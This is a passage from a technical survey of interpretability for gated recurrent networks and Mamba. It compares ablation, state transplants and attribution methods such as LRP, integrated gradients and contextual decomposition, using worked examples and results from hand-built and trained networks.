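In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) studied the English model with the number units. They gave it the same words after different openings and measured how long each unit's activity differed. About 70% of the second-layer units stopped differing within three words, and only 13% differed for more than seven. The two number units had timescales of about three words, and unit 1150 had one of about seven. Unit 1150 also had a larger number of strong connections to other units' input and forget gates than any other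 unit.

Chien and colleagues used the units' timescales and connections to identify two groups. Nine "controller" units were densely connected to one another and projected strongly to the gates of other units. Ten "integrator" units had long timescales but ordinary connections. The researchers removed each group and compared the drop in the probability of the correct next word with the drop from removing the same number of random units.

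| Group removed | Damage over all words | Damage on the last word of a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | More than random units | Less than random units |
| Integrators | Less than random units | More than random units |

Whether a group of units looks important therefore depends on where in the sentence one measures. Averaged over all words, the integrators would seem to matter less than randomly chosen units, but the model seems to use them at the ends of sentences, where it has more context. The effect at the ends of sentences was small, about a third of a standard deviation.

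The ablations do not establish everything the labels imply. Removing the controllers damaged predictions, but the experiment did not record whether other units' gates then opened or closed at the wrong moments. Chien and colleagues did not find the link between long timescales and strong gate connections in a GRU or in an LSTM with 100 units per layer. The GRU was a much weaker language model, so the difference may come from its training rather than its architecture.

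### The value that replaces a unit

Ablation replaces a unit's value with another number, and the choice of number affects the result. Suppose a unit stays at -0.8 whatever the network reads. It carries no information about the input, but during training the other units' weights have adapted to that constant value. Setting it to zero shifts everything that depends on it and may cause errors, which a researcher could mistake for evidence that the unit carried information.

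Replacing the unit's value with its average would avoid this mistake but can create others. A unit that holds -1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones has an average of 0, a value it never takes between subject and verb. In convolutional networks, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero. They warn that setting a unit to a value far outside its usual range could drastically reduce performance, whatever the unit does.

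The timing of switching off a unit also matters in an LSTM. A unit's cell value reaches the rest of the network only through its hidden value, so holding either at zero for the whole sentence has the same effect on the output. Zeroing them for a single step can have different effects, because zeroing only the hidden value leaves the cell value intact. The agreement studies removed units for the whole sentence, so they don't show whether a unit mattered when it stored the grammatical number, while it held it or when it released it.

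### Overwriting a state in a maze

A more natural replacement is a state the network itself produced on another occasion. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, used this approach on networks that choose actions. Their paper covers plain recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, but the overwriting experiment used only a GRU. They trained it with evolution strategies, testing random changes to the weights and favoring those that scored well.

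The GRU steered an agent through mazes on a 10-by-10 grid, and its input showed only the 3-by-3 area of the maze around the agent. Whenever the agent reached the goal, it went back to the start, but the GRU kept its hidden state and could use what it had learned about the maze. The agent typically needed about 250 steps to explore and settle on an efficient route. After that, the GRU's hidden state repeated the same loop on every run.

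Li and colleagues took a hidden state from such a loop and gave it to the agent at the start. They also looked for the directions in the state (weighted combinations of all the units) that correlated best with the shape of the route. They then replaced parts of the transplanted state with random values.

| Hidden state at the start | Typical steps to settle on a route |
|---|---|
| Empty | 250 |
| Copied from a settled agent | 50 |
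| Copied, keeping only the route-related directions and randomizing the rest | 50 |
| Copied, randomizing only the route-related directions | 250 |

Randomizing the other directions did not slow the agent down, though it should have if random values simply broke the GRU. With the route-related directions randomized, the agent typically took as long as one with an empty memory, as if it had lost its knowledge of the maze but could still explore. Together, these results are better evidence than a single ablation, because they show both that the agent needed the route-related directions for its head start and that those directions were enough to provide it.

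The steps in the table are the peaks of histograms, so individual runs may have behaved differently. Li and colleagues also don't state how many directions they kept, which makes it hard to judge their conclusion that a small part of the state holds almost all the information needed for navigation. In a separate analysis, at least ten directions had correlations above 0.7 with the route.

The experiment also doesn't show which gates stored the route. A GRU's update gate acts on each unit separately, but each of these directions combines all the units, so even someone who knew exactly which directions held the route could not tell which gates had stored it. To find out, Li and colleagues would have had to change the gates during exploration and check whether the route still appeared in the state.

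## Attribution methods that trace a decision through the gates

Interventions on units and states show what a network's behavior depends on, but people who question a single decision usually want to know which inputs led to it. Attribution methods try to measure this. Gates make that harder because a gate multiplies a signal, either new content or a stored value, and arithmetic alone doesn't determine how to divide credit for a product between its two factors.

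A made-up unit illustrates the problem. An LSTM reads "not good", and the unit is empty until "good", so its cell value afterwards is just what it writes at that word. "Not" affects it only through the previous hidden state. Each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is removed:

```
input gate = σ(2·good + 1·not)
candidate  = tanh(1·good - 2·not)
```

With both words present, the gate is 0.95 and the candidate is -0.76, so the unit writes -0.73. Suppose this counts towards a negative verdict. The unit would write +0.67 with "good" alone and -0.70 with "not" alone. The score of "good" in "not good" can range from -0.73 to +0.73, depending on the attribution method.

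### Removing words and following gradients

The most general attribution methods work on any network. In the formulas below, f(x) is the network's score for one class, x_td is coordinate d of the vector for word t, and b is a baseline input that stands for "no information".

```
occlusion             R_t = f(x) - f(x with the vector of word t set to zero)
gradient              R_t = sum over d of (∂f/∂x_td)²
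gradient times input  R_t = sum over d of x_td · ∂f/∂x_td
integrated gradients  R_t = sum over d of (x_td - b_td) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_td da,
                            with the gradient taken at b + a(x - b), a from 0 to 1
```

Occlusion runs the network again without the word, so every later gate takes a new value. In the example it gives "not" a score of -1.40 and "good" a score of -0.02. The score for "good" is close to zero because, once "not" is there, the unit writes about the same amount with or without "good", although "good" alone would have a large effect. The two scores add up to -1.42, about twice the value they are meant to explain. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* that occlusion needs one extra run per word, whereas the plain gradient and gradient times input need only one forward and one backward pass.

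Gradients also account for changes in the gates, but only infinitesimal ones, so a word that has saturated a gate gets little credit for it. The plain gradient also has no sign, so it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) used the plain gradient to rank the words in a set of film reviews by their relevance to the class "very positive". The top ten included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully".

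Integrated gradients reduce the saturation problem by following the gates along the whole path from the baseline b to the input x. The scores add up to f(x) - f(b), the difference between the model's outputs at those two points. However, most points on the path are blends of word vectors that don't correspond to real text, and the result depends on the baseline. *Beyond Word Importance*, the paper that introduced contextual decomposition, used a sequence of periods as the baseline and had to rescale the scores for each review. Numerical problems still made about 6% of the Yelp reviews unusable.

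### Passing relevance through a gate

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. Each layer passes on the total it received, apart from what goes to constants and to a small term that prevents division by zero. For a weighted sum, each input receives a share proportional to what it added. Arras, Montavon and colleagues proposed a rule for the products in LSTMs and GRUs that gives everything to the signal and nothing to the gate:

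```
weighted sum  z_j = sum over i of z_i w_ij :   R_i = sum over j of (z_i w_ij / z_j) · R_j
product       z_p = z_gate · z_signal      :   R_gate = 0,   R_signal = R_p
```

In the example, the candidate receives the full -0.73. Its inputs are +1 from "good" and -2 from "not", which add up to -1. "Good" therefore gets +0.73 and "not" gets -1.45.

The rule still takes the gate's value into account, because a nearly closed gate makes the product small, and the layers above then pass little relevance back to that product. Arras and colleagues argue that the gate has therefore already had its effect in the forward pass. In a later chapter, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that designers introduced gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves.

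The chapter also offers a mathematical justification. It models the relevance of a product as σ(z_gate) · tanh(z_signal) · c, where c is a constant, and expands this expression around the nearest point where it is zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the expression is zero only where the signal is zero, and the nearest such point has the same gate value. Since the gate doesn't differ between the two points, it receives no credit. This result is approximate because of the tanh. The argument depends on comparing the actual run with one in which the signal is missing and the gate is unchanged, so explaining why the gate was open requires a different comparison.

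If the candidate depends only on the current token, this rule scores each token as its term in the unrolled sum times a constant. In a standard LSTM, some of the relevance also flows through the candidate to the previous hidden state, which is how "not" gets a score in the example. Arras, Montavon and colleagues found such context effects in a bidirectional LSTM. When they explained the class "very negative", "not" counted toward the class when it came before "good" or "funny", and "n't" counted against it when it came before "waste". These patterns are plausible, but the researchers judged them by eye.

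The rule fails if an input acts only by moving a gate. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues showed this with a game in which an agent moves left or right and collects coins, which earn a reward only after the agent has picked up a moneybag. They trained a simplified LSTM, without forget or output gates, to predict the total reward from the agent's actions. The network stored the moneybag in memory and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter. Because the rule passes no relevance through the gates, it gave all the credit to the coins and none to the moneybag.

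Two other rules did detect the moneybag. One gives half of the relevance to the gate and half to the signal, and the other divides it in proportion to their values. When the signal is negative, the proportional rule can assign shares much larger than the relevance being divided. With a gate of 0.5 and a signal of -0.4, the values add up to 0.1, so the gate receives five times the relevance and the signal receives minus four times. The game's network avoided this problem because it used only positive signals. On a standard LSTM for film reviews, both alternatives were almost no better than random at finding the words whose removal changed the decision, while the original rule was among the best methods.

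Arras and colleagues also propose changing the network to make it easier to explain. The design that is simplest to explain has no gates. In another, external inputs reach the memory only through the candidate, and the gates receive only the outputs of other cells.

### Scores built from the LSTM's own memory

Murdoch and Szlam's first method scores a word by how much tanh(c) changes when the network reads it. They multiply this change by the final output gate o_T and the output weights w_k for class k:

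```
first score      exp( w_k · [ o_T * (tanh(c_j) - tanh(c_(j-1))) ] )
corrected score  exp( w_k · [ o_T * (tanh(e_1 + ... + e_j) - tanh(e_1 + ... + e_(j-1))) ] )
```

Here e_j is word j's term in the unrolled sum, after all the later forget gates have scaled it. Multiplying either score across all the words gives exp(w_k · h_T), which the network uses to compute the class probability.

The two scores attribute forgetting to different words. In the earlier three-token example, the cell held 0.60, then 0.49, then -0.115. The first score, the change in tanh(c), is +0.54, -0.08 and -0.57, so the last token's score includes the effect of erasing half of the old value. The corrected scores are +0.26, -0.02 and -0.35, because the first two tokens no longer get credit for what the network later forgot. Murdoch and Szlam introduced the correction because the first score often marked words as important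 when they were not.

Murdoch and Szlam tested their phrase classifier on reviews and on WikiMovies, a set of more than 100,000 questions about films with matching Wikipedia articles. The LSTM answered 80.1% of the WikiMovies questions correctly. Patterns such as "film adapted from" followed by a name reached 74.3% when chosen with the corrected score, 69.4% with the first score and 57.4% with gradients. The correction helped most on questions about genre, where it raised accuracy from 42% to 65%. It slightly lowered accuracy on finding a director's films, from 84% to 82%.

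Both scores credit each word with everything the network wrote while reading it. In the "not good" example, "good" therefore gets the whole -0.73 and "not" gets nothing from this unit.

### Splitting the gates between a phrase and its context

Contextual decomposition keeps track of which words contributed to each gate and candidate, so that it can separate a phrase's own part of every state (β) from the rest (γ):

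```
c_t = β^c_t + γ^c_t        h_t = β_t + γ_t        score of the phrase for class k = w_k · β_T
```

The sigmoid and tanh functions stand in the way, because tanh(a + b) is not tanh(a) + tanh(b). The method adds the inputs in every possible order, notes how much the function changes with each one, and averages the results. For two inputs, the share of a is:

```
L(a) = 1/2 · [ tanh(a) - tanh(0) + tanh(a + b) - tanh(b) ]
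```

In the example, this splits the candidate of -0.76 into +0.48 from "good" and -1.24 from "not". For the gate, the constant always comes first in the ordering, so it gets σ(0) = 0.50. "Good" then adds 0.30 and "not" adds 0.15. Multiplying every part of the gate by every part of the candidate gives six terms:

| Part of the gate | Times "good" in the candidate (+0.48) | Times "not" in the candidate (-1.24) |
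|---|---|---|
| Constant (0.50) | +0.24 | -0.62 |
| "good" (0.30) | +0.15 | -0.37 |
| "not" (0.15) | +0.07 | -0.19 |

For the phrase "good", the method adds only the terms without "not", which gives +0.39. The total for "not" is -0.81. For "not good", the method adds all six terms and gets -0.73. Subtracting the two single-word scores from the phrase score leaves about -0.30, which comes from the two mixed terms and measures the interaction between the words. The full method then splits tanh(c) in the same way but multiplies both parts by the whole output gate. *Beyond Word Importance* reports that splitting the output gate as well did not improve the results.

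The paper tested the method on an LSTM that classified film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with 87.2% accuracy. People had labeled the sentiment of phrases in this dataset as well as whole sentences. The researchers selected reviews in which a phrase covering one to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. They then measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 (no separation in the right direction) to 1 (complete separation).

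| Method | Separation of positive and negative phrases | Correlation with word weights, film reviews | Correlation with word weights, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Occlusion | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Murdoch and Szlam's corrected score | 0 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

The last two columns compare the scores for single words with the weights of a logistic regression, a simple model that ignores word order. Contextual decomposition did best on film reviews, but Murdoch and Szlam's score did slightly better on Yelp. Contextual decomposition also clearly separated the interactions in phrases like "isn't a bad film" from those in phrases like "isn't very interesting", while occlusion gave the two groups overlapping interactions around zero.

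Arras and colleagues make the strong objection that neither comparison is adequate, because the logistic regression and the phrase labels both leave out context that an LSTM can use. If an LSTM treats "favorite" as negative after "used to be", a faithful account of the word's effect should be negative too. Contextual decomposition tends to give "favorite" its usual positive score because it moves the mixed terms elsewhere. It therefore describes how the network combines words, but its score for a single word doesn't predict the effect of removing that word. In the example, "good" scores +0.39, although removing it would hardly change the result.

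### REAT's additive decomposition

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, introduced REAT, which works on the hidden state instead of the cell. It assumes that each step keeps a share α_t of the previous hidden state and adds something new. The score of word t is the new part, reduced by all the later shares:

```
R_t = w_k · [ (h_t - α_t * h_(t-1)) * α_(t+1) * ... * α_T ]
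```

A GRU fits this form exactly, with α_t as the share of the old state that it keeps. An LSTM doesn't fit exactly because its hidden state is the cell state passed through a tanh and multiplied by the output gate. Du and colleagues ignore the tanh and use α_t = f_t * o_t / o_(t-1). This value can exceed 1, which makes it hard to read as a share. For example, if the forget gate is 0.9 and the output gate opens from 0.1 to 0.9, α_t is 8.1.

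The scores add up to the class score for any values of α_t, because the terms for neighboring steps cancel. An exact total is therefore no evidence that the method divides the credit correctly.

To test the scores, Du and colleagues collected 142 film-review texts with two parts joined by "but". For each method, they deleted the part it ranked higher and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell on average.

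| Method | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| REAT | 0.318 | 0.311 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.253 | 0.255 |
| Plain gradient | 0.243 | 0.272 |
| REAT without forgetting (α_t = 1) | 0.207 | 0.213 |
| Gradient times input | 0.199 | 0.301 |
| LIME | 0.188 | 0.209 |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's answers on altered copies of the text. REAT's lead was clear on the LSTM but small on the GRU. The version without forgetting did much worse on both, which suggests that the gates' record of what was kept is useful for attribution.

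Du and colleagues chose this test themselves, and it suits REAT. The test used each method only to choose between two long pieces of text. REAT scores a piece directly, whereas most of the other methods required adding up word scores. The comparison also left out occlusion, LRP and contextual decomposition. The researchers decided against deleting single words because deleting even irrelevant ones could break the grammar and cause large drops, so the results don't show how well REAT ranks words.

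### From LSTMs to Mamba

Mamba's hidden-attention form is the unrolled sum with an added term for reading the state. The weight of input j on output i in one channel is:

```
weight(i, j) = C_i · (A_(j+1) · ... · A_i) · B_j
```

B_j scales what enters the state, the A terms determine how much of it remains, and C_i determines how the layer reads it out. All of them depend on the input, but the formula uses their values without tracing how the input set them. Averaging these weights over the channels gives the same explanation for every class. A second method, Mamba-Attribution, combines the weights with gradients for the class being explained. Ali and colleagues take these gradients at the output of the whole block, so the gradients also reflect the gate that multiplies the layer's output.

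Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, adapted relevance propagation to this architecture. They began with gradient times input and looked for the places where the total relevance changes on its way back. One is the selective scan, the recurrent part of the layer, because A, B and C themselves depend on the input. Their remedy is to treat all three as constants. Another is the output gate. Both factors of that product depend on the input, so gradient times input counts the product twice. Here they give half of the relevance to each factor. (They also treat the sigmoid inside Mamba's activation function as a constant.)

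They tested each choice by removing inputs in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least. The score is the area between the two curves of the network's output, so a higher score is better.

| Version of MambaLRP | Film reviews | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Scan parameters not held constant | 0.577 | 0.144 |
| No correction at the output gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
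| Output gate held constant, all relevance to the signal | 1.577 | 3.592 |

Holding the gates inside Mamba's scan constant greatly improved the scores, but holding the output gate constant made them worse. Arras and colleagues' rule, which worked best for LSTMs, is therefore the wrong choice for Mamba's output gate. A likely reason is that this gate can grow without bound and be slightly negative, instead of staying between 0 and 1, so it carries content of its own.

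The first comparison shows that gradients are a poor way to measure how much tokens influence these models through the scan's gates. It doesn't prove that the influence is small. On the photographs, plain gradient times input scored -0.018, about the same as random scores, while Mamba-Attribution reached 2.676.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared MambaLRP's maps with records of where people looked. The two agreed closely for medical images but much less for natural photographs. This comparison measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a faithful map of a model that relies on the background should not match human gaze.

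### Reading a video decision from the selective scan

The most recent method, *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026), traces a video classifier's decision in a single forward pass. It is applied to VideoMamba, which divides each frame into patches and scans them in both directions. The classifier reads its answer from a special token that comes last in the backward scan. READ unrolls the scan for this token's position to get the exact contribution of every patch position to the state. It then uses the value of the output gate at that position to convert each contribution into a score for the class, and adds up the scores from all the layers.

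The conversion is only approximate because it leaves out how later layers transform what earlier ones produced. Positions in later layers also already mix several patches, so credit for a position is not the same as credit for the patch that was originally there. READ also corrects for the convolution that mixes neighboring patches, keeps only the 96 most heavily weighted channels in each layer, and lowers scores on which the layers disagree.

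Trędowicz and colleagues measured how quickly the class score rose when they inserted the highest-ranked parts of a video, compared with how it behaved when they removed them. These are the results for the small VideoMamba, where a higher number is better:

| Dataset | Ranking frames: READ | Ranking frames: MambaLRP | Ranking patches in space and time: READ | Ranking patches in space and time: MambaLRP |
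|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something V2 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.390 | 0.474 |
| Kinetics-400 | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.452 | 0.547 |
| COIN | 0.298 | 0.253 | 0.547 | 0.610 |

READ ranked frames better than MambaLRP on two of the three datasets, though only slightly on Kinetics-400. MambaLRP ranked patches better on all three. READ also needed far less memory. One version of it added 0.06 GB to an ordinary run of the medium model, while a fast version of MambaLRP added 7.01 GB.

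COIN consists of instructional videos in which people have marked when each step takes place. READ's top-ranked frame fell within the marked step in 53% to 59% of clips, depending on the size of the model. The figure was 47% to 50% for MambaLRP and 44% to 52% for random scores. READ therefore had a modest advantage, and MambaLRP was close to chance on this measure.

The order of the scan explains part of the difference. In the backward scan, the first frame comes just before the position that the classifier reads, so its content has had little time to decay. MambaLRP ranked the first frame highest in 67.0% of 300 Kinetics clips and READ in 28.0%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. READ partly corrects for the effect of position by dividing each frame's score by the square root of how much any content at that position could have reached the classifier. Its better ranking of frames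 may therefore come partly from this correction and not only from the unrolled scan. A bias towards the first frame is not necessarily an error, because the model itself may rely too heavily on that frame.

### Fixed gates and moving gates

In the "not good" example, "not" mainly reverses the candidate. It could also work by closing the gate, as in a second made-up unit:

```
input gate = σ(3·good - 6·not)
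candidate  = tanh(1·good)
```

This unit would write 0.73 for "good" alone, but it writes only 0.04 when "good" follows "not". For both units, the table gives each method's scores for the value written to the cell.

| Method | Treatment of the input gate | "not" reverses the candidate: "not" / "good" | "not" closes the gate: "not" / "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Recomputed | -1.40 / -0.02 | -0.69 / +0.04 |
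| Gradient times input | Moves slightly | -0.83 / +0.33 | -0.21 / +0.12 |
| Integrated gradients (zero baseline) | Moves along the path | -1.20 / +0.47 | -0.30 / +0.34 |
| LRP, all to the signal | Fixed | -1.45 / +0.73 | 0 / +0.04 |
| LRP, half to the gate | Receives half the credit | -0.85 / +0.12 | +0.04 / 0 |
| Unrolled sum | Fixed | 0 / -0.73 | 0 / +0.04 |
| Contextual decomposition | Split between the words | -0.81 / +0.39, interaction -0.30 | 0 / +0.57, interaction -0.53 |

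When "not" closes the gate, the methods with a fixed gate give it a score of zero, although it removed almost all of the positive value. Passing half of the relevance through the gate doesn't help, because LRP distributes only the value that got through, and a closed gate lets almost nothing through. Passing half worked for the moneybag because the moneybag opened a gate. Contextual decomposition also gives "not" a score of zero, but it records the effect in the interaction, so a user has to look at the phrase, not just the single words.

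Murdoch and Szlam's scores, REAT and READ all treat the gates' values as fixed. MambaLRP does the same inside the scan but lets credit pass through the output gate, while contextual decomposition splits the input and forget gates but not the output gate. These choices matter less when a gate would have had nearly the same value without a given word. A user can check this by removing the word, running the network again and comparing the gates.

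## Tests on networks whose correct explanation is known

When attribution methods disagree, as they did about "not" in the two made-up units, researchers can't use an ordinary trained network to tell which is right, because they don't know in advance what its decisions depend on. They have therefore used test cases where this is known. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of four LSTMs by hand, so how each one reaches its answer is known from its construction. Others trained networks on data to which they had added the only useful signal.

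### Opposite forget gates, identical answers

One of Hao's networks determines whether a string contains more a's than b's. Another reads nested round and square brackets and predicts which kind has to close next. The other two both read strings of a's, b's, c's and d's and output "true" if the string contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", with any other symbols allowed in between. For example, "aacb" is true because an "a" comes before the "b". All four networks solve their tasks perfectly.

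For the shared task, Hao built a counter network and an automaton network. The counter network has seven units. Four count the a's, b's, c's and d's so far, and three count the b's, c's and d's that complete one of the pairs. The automaton network has one active unit at a time, which represents the latest symbol and any information about earlier symbols that the task requires. At each step, the network clears that unit and activates the next.

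```
counter network      forget gates = σ(50) ≈ 1
                     input gate of the "b after a" counter = σ(100·h_a - 50)
automaton network    forget gates = σ(-50) ≈ 0
                     input gates = σ(W h_(t-1) + b)
```

Here h_a is the hidden value of the unit that counts a's. It is 0 before the first "a", 0.54 after one and 0.84 after two, so the input gate rises from almost 0 to 0.98 and then to almost 1. A "b" therefore adds to the "b after a" counter only if an "a" came before it.

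The automaton network loses its whole cell state at every step, but the previous hidden state still sets the input gates. When the network reads the "b" in "aacb", the candidate marks every unit that stands for a "b", and the input gates let through only the one that fits the earlier symbols. The network therefore carries memory from step to step through the hidden state and the input gates.

The two networks classify every string identically, although the counter network keeps its entire cell state at each step and the automaton network keeps none of it. Someone who judged memory by the forget gates would wrongly conclude that the automaton network has none. In the counter network, the forget gates show that the counts survive, but the count of c's survives as fully as the count of a's, even though the "c" in "aacb" doesn't affect the answer. The forget gates in both networks also have the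 same values for every string, so they can't explain why one string is true and another false. The counter network's input gates are more informative, because the gate of the "b after a" counter is open at the "b" because of the a's. This explains the decision once one knows what the unit counts.

The automaton network would still work as one of Levy and colleagues' simplified LSTMs, because its candidate depends only on the current symbol. The bracket network instead preserves information through the candidate. The unit that holds its answer has a forget gate of 0 at every step, and the candidate rewrites the unit's value from the new bracket or from brackets stored in other units.

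These constructions prove what an LSTM can do, but not what training usually produces. In Lakretz and colleagues' trained models, the number units did hold their content with high forget gates. But a closed forget gate in an unfamiliar network doesn't show that the information is gone.

### Attribution scores for "aacb"

Hao tested five attribution methods on the four networks. For layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Hao used the version that gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. By Hao's standard, an explanation of the answer "true" for "aacb" should credit both a's and the "b", but not the "c". The table shows which symbols get a clearly nonzero score.

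| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | b | second a, c, b |
| Plain gradient | second a, c, b | b |
| Gradient times input | b | b |
| Integrated gradients | both a's, b | no clear pattern |
| LRP | b | b |

On the counter network, occlusion misses the a's because when one is removed, the other still opens the gate. Gradient times input misses them because the gate is saturated, and LRP misses them because it assigns no relevance to gates. The plain gradient measures the effect of adding a small amount of any symbol at a given position. Adding a small amount of "b" at the position of the "c" would raise the "b after a" counter, so the "c" gets a high score although it had no effect.

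Integrated gradients give the right answer on this network. As the method scales the string up from a baseline of zeros, the counter's input gate stays shut for about the first 40% of the path and then opens abruptly. Each "a" is credited with about 0.13 for that jump, and the "b" gets about 0.27 as its own contribution grows.

On the automaton network, earlier symbols act only through saturated input gates, so the simpler gradient methods and LRP credit only the last symbol. Occlusion fails because replacing a symbol with zeros leaves no unit active, which resets the network as if a new string were starting. Zeroing the "c" therefore also erases the a's, and occlusion credits the "c" with their effect. Deleting the "c" from the string instead would not change the answer.

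The ranking changes again on the other tasks. Occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients handle the comparison of a's and b's well, but the plain gradient is zero for every symbol. This is partly because Hao's version of the method adds up signed derivatives, which cancel. Squaring them first would give every symbol the same positive score, which would be no more useful. On the bracket task, all three gradient methods give zeros throughout. Only LRP reliably highlights the matching bracket, although it also gives smaller scores to other open brackets.

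Hao also ran a deletion test on 100 random strings that were true. Hao repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring symbol and recomputed the scores until none of the four pairs remained. The table shows the average share of the string deleted, so lower is better.

| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
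| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Plain gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |

In the deletion test, integrated gradients come close to the best possible result on one network and do about as badly as random order on the other, although the two networks give identical answers. Deletion is a fair test here because any string of the four symbols is valid input, whereas deleting words from a sentence can leave nonsense. Occlusion still does well on the automaton network despite highlighting an irrelevant "c", so a good deletion score doesn't guarantee that every highlighted symbol mattered.

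### Saturation and blank scores

Saturated gates and candidates have gradients close to zero. Hao measured the effect by multiplying the input to the counter network's candidates by increasingly large factors. At a factor of 8, gradient times input gave zero for every symbol of "accb". Integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at a factor of 64, but their pattern differed between factors of 8, 16 and 64, although the networks were almost identical. The differences are probably due to numerical error. In this network the factor only rescales the input, so the exact integrals should be nearly equal, but larger factors concentrate the gradient in a shorter part of the path, which a calculation in finite steps can miss.

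LRP has a different problem in the network that compares the numbers of a's and b's. After "aabb", the stored count is back at zero. If another "b" follows, LRP gives the first four symbols a score of zero, because it passes relevance back to them in proportion to the stored count. But each of them changed the count as much as the last "b" did. Hao made the gates less saturated, which left a small remainder in the cell, and measured how often beginnings with equal numbers of a's and b's still got a score of zero.

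| Gate value | Average remainder in the cell | Accuracy | Blank scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.982 | -0.0087 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.998 | -0.0013 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 0.999 | -0.0005 | 100% | 22.0% |
| 0.99995 | -0.00002 | 100% | 92.3% |
| 0.999994 | -0.000003 | 100% | 99.8% |

The constant that prevents division by zero makes this worse. In Hao's tests, once the remainder is smaller than the constant's value of 0.001, the constant absorbs more than half of the relevance that should reach the earlier symbols.

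### Two replies to Hao's results

Trained networks may be less saturated than Hao's. The fixed gates in Hao's networks, such as the forget gates of the counter and automaton networks, differ from 0 or 1 by far less than a trillionth. The table partly supports this reply, since gates of 0.998 gave almost perfect accuracy and few blank scores. Softer gates would also let some gradient through to the a's in "aacb". But they would do little for LRP on the automaton network, because that network carries its memory through the input gates, and LRP gives gates no credit whatever their values. Karpathy and colleagues also found that saturated gates are common in the upper layers of trained networks.

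It is also unclear whether a symbol that matters only by enabling a later one is "relevant". If a symbol is relevant when deleting it alone would change the answer, only the "b" in "aacb" is relevant, because one "a" is enough. The two a's are still relevant as a group, since deleting both changes the answer. If a symbol is relevant when it supplies the content that the output layer reads, again only the "b" is relevant, so LRP is right and Hao's expected answer is too broad.

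This reply justifies giving some of the a's no credit, but not giving credit to the "c", which is irrelevant under all of these definitions. It also doesn't help someone who asks why "aacb" is true and "cb" is false, because the a's are the only difference between the two strings and LRP gives them no credit.

### Arithmetic with trained LSTMs

Arras and colleagues used trained networks and a task with a less ambiguous answer. Each input was a sequence of number pairs. At two random positions, the first coordinate held a relevant number. At all other positions, the second coordinate held an irrelevant one. They trained 50 single-unit LSTMs to add the two relevant numbers and another 50 to subtract the second from the first. All of them learned the task almost exactly, including on sequences longer than those used in training. A correct attribution to the first relevant number should have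 a correlation of 1 with its value. For the second, the correlation should be 1 for addition and -1 for subtraction.

| Method | Addition, first / second number | Subtraction, first / second number | Subtraction, share of scores on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / -0.99 | 99% |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / -0.99 | 98% |
| Occlusion | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / -0.69 | 25% |
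| Contextual decomposition | 1.00 / 1.00 | -0.26 / -0.50 | 49% |
| LRP, half to the gate | 0.29 / 0.51 | 0.08 / -0.29 | 42% |

A network can add numbers without tracking their order, but to subtract it has to track which number came first, and Arras and colleagues point out that this depends on the gates. Occlusion and contextual decomposition fail only on subtraction. The researchers suggest that occlusion fails because it leaves only one relevant number in the input, when the network has always received two. They suspect that contextual decomposition fails because of saturated gates, which would mean that saturation is a problem in trained networks as well as hand-built ones.

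The same version of LRP that missed the a's in "aacb" does almost perfectly here, largely because the task has no separate markers pointing to the relevant numbers. The adding task usually includes them, but Arras and colleagues removed them because it is not clear what score a marker should get. A marker works much like the "a" in "aacb", since it adds nothing to the sum but determines which numbers are added. Without markers, their test can't reveal the failure that Hao found.

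They also removed up to three words from each of 1,849 film-review sentences, and scaled the resulting change in accuracy so that removing random words scored 0 and removing words chosen by occlusion scored 100. When they removed the most relevant words from correctly classified sentences, LRP scored 97, contextual decomposition 92 and gradient times input 66. When they removed the least relevant words from misclassified sentences, which should raise accuracy, LRP scored 49, contextual decomposition 36 and gradient times input 31.

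The methods rank differently than they did on subtraction, where gradient times input succeeded and contextual decomposition failed. Occlusion was unreliable on subtraction but sets the upper end of this scale because it measures nearly the same thing as the test. Arras and colleagues call success on the arithmetic task necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method. By that standard, they would have to reject contextual decomposition, which did well on real sentences.

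### Documents with a known source for each sentence

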